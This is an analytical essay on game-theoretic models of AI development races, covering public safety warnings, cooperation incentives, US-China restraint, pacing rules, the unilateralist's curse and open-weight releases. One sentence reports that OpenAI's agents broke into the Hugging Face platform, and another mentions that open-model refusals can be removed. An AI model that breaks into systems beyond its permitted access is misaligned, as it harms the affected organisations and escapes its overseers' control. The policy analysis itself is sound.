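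Safety and competition are hard to separate when a safety finding reveals a laboratory's progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access and helped defenders patch their systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of a laboratory that has proof of a danger. A public warning lets defenders act, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is advanced enough to have created the danger. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

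In the model, laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if the rival speeds up. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but in a wide range of cases it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each warning. Compulsory publication would remove the bias towards silence, so each warning would be stronger evidence of progress, and a rival that responds to only some voluntary warnings would respond to every compulsory one.

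Although a public warning can lead a rival to speed up, Ding finds that warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory gives them only to prevent an accident that would harm it too. Adding a confidential channel makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. This favours rules under which developers promptly report dangers to regulators and to the people who can fix them, but delay or avoid publishing details that reveal their progress.

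### What makes cooperation easier

Competing companies do not always race to the bottom. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The numbers below are invented to show how the factors work, and each cell gives company A's payoff first.

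| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A is careless** | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from being careful and 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from being careless. Each factor changes one of these numbers:

- High trust: a higher *p*.
- Shared upside: more than 10 for each company when both are careful.
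- Low exposure: more than 2 for a company that is careful alone.
- Low advantage: less than 12 for a company that is careless alone.
- Shared downside: less than 4 for each when both are careless.

Trust alone doesn't help in this table, because A gets 2 more by being careless whatever B does. Now suppose that customers prefer the safer product, so that a company gets 3 for being careful alone and only 8 for being careless alone. A should then be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is more than one-third, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If liability law also costs a careless company 1 in every case, A should be careful if there is any chance that B will be.

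Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. These forces are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

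### How much competition adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate competition from the other reasons to hurry. The model follows three developers from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower development leaves more time for safety research. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard of a catastrophe before a developer will accept it. For a racing developer the answer is about 8.3 percentage points, made up as follows:

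| Reason to hurry | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25 |
| Harm to others: each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves the chance of winning the commercial prize | 7.5 |

If one rule set the pace for all three developers, they would together accept a month of delay for 0.25. The other two reasons no longer apply, because the rule reflects the harm to all three and one of them gets the prize at any speed.

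Developers who race build advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it from 50% of each developer's compute to 0.06%. If the rule could delay advanced AI by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If developers first have to count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to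 every reason to hurry, including the prize.

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not measure real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The 7.5 is therefore the remainder after accounting for discounting and harm to others. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and harm to others becomes the larger part. So even in this model, competition is the main cause only if the danger is high. The more dependable result is that competition and harm to others make each other worse.

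In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

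Once the number of firms racing to build AGI passes a critical point, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the website of the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm would free each of them from having to keep up with the others.

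### Where the race models fall short

Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with one finish line and one prize. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which still rewards speed if leads are valuable. They add that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment but can also make firms wait for their rivals to experiment first.

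In Gan's less extreme contest, a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, so the risk depends heavily on how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also makes the race look too safe by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a losing team can run a dangerous test too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, teams take fewer precautions. Safety can fall by half when enmity is at its maximum, teams have no information, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Half of the benefit of a team's precautions then comes when its rival wins, and a team with maximum enmity places no value on that outcome.

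The race models also assume that safety only slows developers down, which leaves out the customers who pay for reliability. Competition is more likely to make developers drop precautions that those customers cannot see or that mainly protect other people.

Finally, rivals may hold back without an agreement if a disaster would be far worse than losing the race, as they do in one of the equilibria in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Researchers have also begun to test how people behave in such races, for example in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

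### Fewer racers, less enmity, common standards

If competition is the problem, merging projects is an obvious remedy. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no information, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%, and a single team takes full precautions. But the single-team result follows from the assumption that rivalry is the only reason to be careless. A lone project could also be careless through overconfidence or haste.

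A merged national project could still be racing a foreign one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore recommends that such a project devote significant intelligence resources to finding out how far China has got. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve safety, and so can adding a public project that puts safety before speed. When an industry has few firms, giving each one more resources can also improve safety, so limits on compute could backfire.

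Lower enmity makes the race safer without reducing the number of teams. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and no information, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A contract requiring the winner to share its profits with the losers would have a similar effect, even between companies that disliked each other.

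Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous, because learning that a rival is close makes a leader hurry to protect its lead, while immediate publication leaves it no lead to protect. However, real releases come late and leave some research private. They also reach foreign rivals and, if the models are open-weight, people who would misuse them.

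Common minimum standards deal with the race most directly. If every team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues had to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the most capable team would still win, and the risk of disaster would be at most 10%. Askell and colleagues suggest that industry bodies can help set and enforce such standards, particularly when a regulator backs them. Observers generally consider the US nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, perhaps because the nuclear regulator can impose penalties.

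A standard that covers only safety work may be partly self-defeating. In Gan's model, when every developer has to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, developers also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research reduces the chance to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

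Even if governments made both kinds of rule binding at home, countries would keep racing each other unless they agreed to stop or each had its own reasons to slow down.

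## The view that shared danger gives rivals reason to hold back

A state that lost control of a very powerful AI could suffer as badly as its rivals. Some writers conclude that the United States and China each have selfish reasons to slow down, provided the other does too. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint "the rational choice for each state". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough.

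Some company heads have said similar things. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma.

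Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du disagree, writing in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma. They recommend narrow cooperation that would not require either country to slow down, for example to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents. Either description can be correct, depending on how large the danger is.

### How danger changes the game

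Suppose, for illustration, that two states, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. They split it evenly if both hold back or both race, and a state that races alone takes all of it. A disaster destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of 900 on each state. The chance of disaster is 2% if one state races and 3% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 98% of 100 minus 2% of 900, which is 80. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

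| Danger of 2% or 3% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −18, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, −18 | 21.5, 21.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if one state races and 12% if both do.

| Danger of 10% or 12% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −90, 0 |
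| **A races** | 0, −90 | −64, −64 |

The game has become a stag hunt. A state that races alone gives up a safe 50 for a gamble worth 0, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does. With these payoffs, the game changes once the danger from a single racer passes 5%.

But restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The confidence needed depends on the danger. At 10% and 12%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 34% likely to do the same. At 6% and 7%, it would have to be 79% sure.

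If the rival is already racing, a state can avoid only the danger it would add by joining, so a large total danger is not enough to make it hold back. In the second table, joining adds two percentage points of danger, too little to outweigh half the prize. If joining raised the danger from 10% to 16%, racing would be worth −102 and holding back −90, so the state would hold back even against a racing rival. But if the rival's race carried a 40% chance of disaster and joining raised it only to 42%, the state would still join, because racing would be worth −349 and holding back −360.

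*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so a second racer adds no danger. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back, once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, unless disaster is certain. In a reply to a reader, the post's author accepts that this changes if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Mutual restraint can then be the only equilibrium.

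### Leaders and laggards

The two states in these tables are equally capable, whereas the model by Roussel and colleagues allows one to be ahead. A state can either pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which improves its odds of winning but creates a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. The table below applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest in which capability matters much more than luck. The leader in the last column would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

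| Cost of disaster, compared with the value of winning | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Both race | Both race |
| Twice as large | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| Four times | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Ten times | Both pause | Both pause |

A developer with a clear lead can pause more easily, since it will probably win anyway. Its rival has little chance unless it races, so only a more serious danger will restrain it. Equal rivals can hold back more easily when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, the level of harm at which they could agree to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of winning, and the level at which each would pause whatever the other did falls from 8.9 to 2.2 times that value.

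The 15% figure is the weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. Those answers concern advanced AI in general. The model requires an estimate of how much of the danger a pause would remove, and Roussel and colleagues assume it would remove all of it.

### A rule for slowing down together

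In these models each side decides once, but real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero up to a maximum. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

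Restraint in the model follows a rule:

- A firm that is behind develops at full speed.
- A leader at the threshold slows to the threshold's pace until its rival catches up. If it is above the threshold, it stops and waits.
- Once the firms are level, both advance with the threshold. If they are above it, both wait for it to catch up.

The leader gives up its lead, which seems strange for a profit-seeking firm, but in return it gets a safe future with a rival that is also holding back. Letting the follower race in the meantime adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm.

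Whether firms will follow the rule depends on how the danger compares with the profits from speed. Suppose that developing at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's profits and takes 10 from its rival's, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms develop at full speed instead of half speed, each gains half of the 10-point difference, or 5 points of growth. A firm that slows to half speed while its rival stays at full speed gives up half of 20, or 10 points. Suppose also that the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold.

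| Chance of disaster per year above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In general, the limits are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the threshold's speed as a share of full speed, *α* is the gain from a firm's own development and *β* is the loss from its rival's. Between the limits, the firms are in a stag hunt. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would be 2.5% and 5%.

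Fudenberg and Koh also work through an intermediate case in which the leader is only slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and the rival then does the same, the leader ends up about 7% better off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader resumes the race and ends up 1.5% worse off. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will reciprocate. The leader loses little if the attempt fails because it sees at once whether the rival has slowed down.

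The rule can fail if the firms adopt it too late. During a pause, capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous and the firms' profits stop growing. With the growth figures above, an 8% annual danger and profits discounted at 15% a year, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety research can catch up in less than about 2.3 years.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, especially when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. If each firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before the rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With the same figures, pacing can survive a delay between development and release of about eight years if the annual danger is 8%, about two years if it is 6%, and only five months if it is 5.2%.

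This version of the model assumes that a hidden AI system endangers nobody until its release. If a laboratory could lose control of the system before then, cheating would be less attractive to the laboratory but more dangerous for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. Gan (2026) finds a similar temptation between states in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Both states gain from a mutual pause, but each could still gain by advancing in secret, so they have to pay for monitoring.

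### Why rivals might race anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. In its model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs the leader *I* and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the leader gets a prize *V*, except for a share *S*, which goes to the follower. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*.

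- The leader expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. A state will rush to deploy first whenever this is positive, however bad the disaster would be.

In one example, the winner takes the whole prize of 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 12% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 900. The leader then expects −30 and the follower −108. Each state therefore tries to lead, although leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and here it runs from about 11 to 134. Doubling the loss to 1,800 raises the upper end to 257 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the range in which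 states act against their own interests.

The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Neither state can then keep AI undeployed, so each can choose only whether to lead or follow. In the earlier example, this means the state that moves first adds no danger. If both states could wait, each would get 0, which is better than −30, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

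Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the result depends on what the rival is assumed to do. In the nuclear case, Tan assumes that the adversary won't attack a state that holds back, so that state stays at peace and its payoff from waiting is about zero. A larger disaster then makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI case, Tan assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. Tan attributes the difference to the absence of a credible second strike in AI, which would let a successful first mover dominate the loser completely. That makes losing worse, but it doesn't show that the rival will deploy regardless.

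The result also weakens if waiting delays the first deployment, because safety in Tan's model improves with research time. In the example, a state would rather wait and let its rival deploy later if the delay cut the danger from 12% to below about 3.3%. When the disaster is worse, a smaller improvement in safety makes waiting worthwhile. If the loss from the disaster were 1,800, a cut to 7.7% would be enough.

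Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon built a model for RAND, a US research organisation, in which cooperation can last if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that the results differ because their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* the race is under way and the rival is expected to accelerate by default. This seems right, and it limits how far each finding applies. Shared danger can keep rivals from starting a race, or let them stop one if each can show the other that it has stopped. But it gives a state little reason to stop if that state believes its rival will continue regardless.

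Tan proposes changing the payoffs by having the winner share the prize. With the figures above, the winner would have to give the loser about 48% of it to keep either state from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two together.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Now suppose the states disagree about the dangers. State A thinks they are 10% and 12%, while state B thinks they are 2% and 3%. A's estimates make this a stag hunt, but B's make it a prisoner's dilemma. B prefers to race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, prefers to race too, although by its own estimate it then expects a payoff of −64. B's scepticism is enough to make both states race, even though A would have held back if B had.

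They could still make a deal. B prefers mutual restraint, worth 50, to a race that both join, worth 21.5. If A could detect a breach and respond in time, its threat to race would restrain B. Otherwise, A would have to offer B more than 30, the amount B expects to gain by racing alone. A could pay 31 and keep 19, which is better than −64. But such payments would give B a reason to appear less worried than it is, and A would gain by exaggerating the danger if that persuaded B to slow down.

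Worry about AI can also make a race worse if each side worries mainly about the other's AI. In Tan's example, the gap between leading and following is 78 when both states' systems are equally safe. If each state thinks its own system has an 8% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has 16%, the gap grows to 154, or to 226 if the disaster means a loss of 1,800. Tan calls the extra incentive to lead a "saviour premium". He notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work partly by the need to get ahead of less responsible developers, although they cannot all be the most careful.

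Even two worried rivals may race if neither knows that the other is worried. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can never restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust two rational firms almost always stop. Faster news of a rival's stop usually helps, but at moderate trust it can do harm, because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

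There is little evidence of what the decision-makers believe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and that Hassabis considers it probably "non-negligible". These are estimates of total risk, so they don't show how much danger each man thinks his own company adds. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments perceive more risk than they used to, citing open letters, opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and the since-rescinded US executive order of 2023. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that states would choose joint restraint in advance if the balance of risk and benefit favoured it for each of them, but does not estimate the probabilities.

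Behaviour is ambiguous too. A state may race because it thinks the danger is small, or because it thinks the danger is large but expects its rival to race. The question Hassabis answered at the Forum separates these motives: would you stop if you knew that the others would? Someone in a stag hunt would say yes, while someone in a prisoner's dilemma would say no. Researchers could ask officials and laboratory staff in both countries this question anonymously, since public answers may be bargaining moves. They could also ask how bad a disaster would be compared with losing the race, and how likely one would be if neither side raced, if only the respondent's side did, if only the other side did, and if both did. Asking each group to guess the other's answers would show whether the rivals disagree or only think they do.

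If they do disagree, an experiment could help explain why. Researchers could give specialists from both countries the same test results and incident reports, and record their estimates of the danger before and after. If the estimates converged, sharing evidence would make restraint easier with little effort. If they still differed, an agreement would have to offer more to the side that sees less danger.

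## The view that the least careful actor sets the risk

A deal between two rivals can prevent a disaster only while nobody else could cause it. If twenty companies in several countries could each release a model that helps people make a biological weapon, the danger would remain even if the two leaders held back. The outcome would depend on the most reckless or most mistaken of the twenty. People who see AI risk as this kind of weakest-link problem worry more about the spread of dangerous capabilities than about rivalry between the leading developers. Their argument applies even to developers that have no wish to beat each other.

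### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers have each built a model whose release would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 40%. With twenty equally careful developers, it is 64%.

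Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, to decide in 1859 that a few would do little harm.

In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does net harm. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, one actor wrongly approves a harmful project with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. A beneficial project fails to happen only if all *N* actors wrongly reject it. Adding actors therefore makes both good and bad projects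 more likely to go ahead.

The curse is strongest for moderately harmful projects and weakens as the harm grows. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the 5% in the example corresponds to a *V* of about −1.6. At −1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four does is about 50%. At −3, the chance is only 1.3% even with ten actors. An argument from the curse to catastrophe must also assume that a catastrophic release could look harmless to a competent tester.

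Real developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If all ten relied on one test and made only the mistakes it caused, the chance of a bad release would be 5%, and it would stay at 5% with a thousand developers. For an intermediate case, suppose the shared test gives all ten the wrong answer 3% of the time, and each developer makes enough separate mistakes to bring its own total to 5%. The chance that at least one of the ten makes a bad release is then 21%.

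Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also weaken the obvious remedy, a majority vote. If ten developers err independently, the chance that a majority wrongly approves a release is about three in a million. If they all rely on the shared test, the chance is 3%, because they all vote the wrong way when the test fails. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that majority voting can still work when errors are somewhat correlated, but no voting rule can correct an error that every voter makes.

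### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

- Share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This fails if the evidence is itself dangerous to share, or if people still disagree after seeing it.
- Discount your own judgement, on the assumption that you are the most optimistic person in the group. If good and bad projects are equally common and estimates are as noisy as the projects are varied, two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and four should require 1.
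- Defer to the group when acting, whatever you privately believe. The group can be a law, a majority vote, or a vote you imagine the others taking.

American microbiologists did something like the last of these in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for it in February 1975.

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses the second remedy and objects to treating the curse as an inherent flaw in collective action, because actors who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. That is true, but the developer who most needs this advice is also the least likely to follow it.

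Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone obeys national law, the curse applies to countries instead, because the country with the most optimistic view of a project will be the one to permit it. This matters greatly for AI. A vote among the developers that built a technology may leave out sceptics who thought it too dangerous to build. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because one overcautious member could block a good release. If each of ten members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good release, the group would block about 40% of good releases.

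A more basic objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the historical record as a reason to welcome such people. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful corrective. The record also includes only actions that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to actions that could cause human extinction.

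### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Nick Bostrom published a broader version of the argument, the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation very likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's article, defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

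Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under it, police cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost anything will appeal to someone. Bostrom illustrates the danger with "easy nukes", an imaginary world in which a small group could easily cause mass destruction.

Ordinary policing would not be enough in that case. Suppose ten million people could build such a weapon and one in a million tried each year. Police who stopped 99% of those ten attempts would still leave about a 10% chance of a successful attack every year. Bostrom therefore sets the standard at making such acts virtually impossible, which would require real-time surveillance of nearly everyone. It would also require far stronger global governance, since an attack could come from any country without that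 surveillance.

These institutions directly threaten liberty. In the same example, a detector that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce ten thousand false suspects a year and ten real ones. A government with such powers could also use them against its opponents, who would have nowhere to flee if it were a world government. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent extreme scenarios.

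The hypothesis is conditional, and nobody has shown that AI will amount to easy nukes, so it is a weak justification for watching everyone, which would certainly do harm. It is a better argument for finding out early which technologies are dangerous. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies for this purpose in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Governments could then concentrate on a few scarce materials or machines and leave most people alone.

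### Releases that nobody can take back

Open-weight models are the main practical case of one developer deciding for everyone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair a faulty safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer do any of this or see what they ask the model to do.

Companies in three countries released strong open-weight models in the last months of 2026, and no single government could have stopped all of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it had published the weights by 5 November. Mistral of France released Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

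The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Three leading closed models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that no earlier open-weight model had come so close to the frontier.

Most measurements show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

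| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

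Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to what open models can do. But all these figures compare only models that outsiders can test. Leading laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models, which thieves could copy before any open model caught up.

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by six to seven months, they would reach that level in October or November.

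### What attackers have done so far

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers take automated hacking tools, which security professionals built to test their own defences, and run them on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models they access through illegal resellers. The tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little.

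The NCSC also found that the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness and, for now, are noisy enough to detect easily. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This evidence partly supports the least-careful-actor view, because cheap models have increased the number of attackers. But the result so far is many preventable attacks rather than a single unstoppable disaster, and the resellers show that closed models leak too.

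The judgement may not hold for long. A week later the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations also fall short of good practice, and a criminal needs to find only one that does.

### The case for openness

Defenders also use open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

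Openness also helps research. Outsiders can examine an open model's internals, repeat each other's experiments on it and adapt it to needs its developer never considered, without the company permission they would need for a closed model.

Allowing only three companies to hold the best models would also concentrate power, because their customers and governments would have to trust those three. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle helps groups that are already powerful to coordinate, and that society is sometimes better off if they cannot. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which is weaker if each boss is likely to leave. The same concern would apply to a licensing board staffed by the leading AI companies.

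These benefits mostly come from models that are useful without being exceptionally dangerous, so a developer may be able to keep many of the benefits while leaving out the most dangerous abilities. Moonshot says it tried to do this, and according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company reduced the hacking data before it released the weights. It should be harder to teach a model missing skills than to remove its refusals, although a determined user could still try.

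### Comparing the remedies

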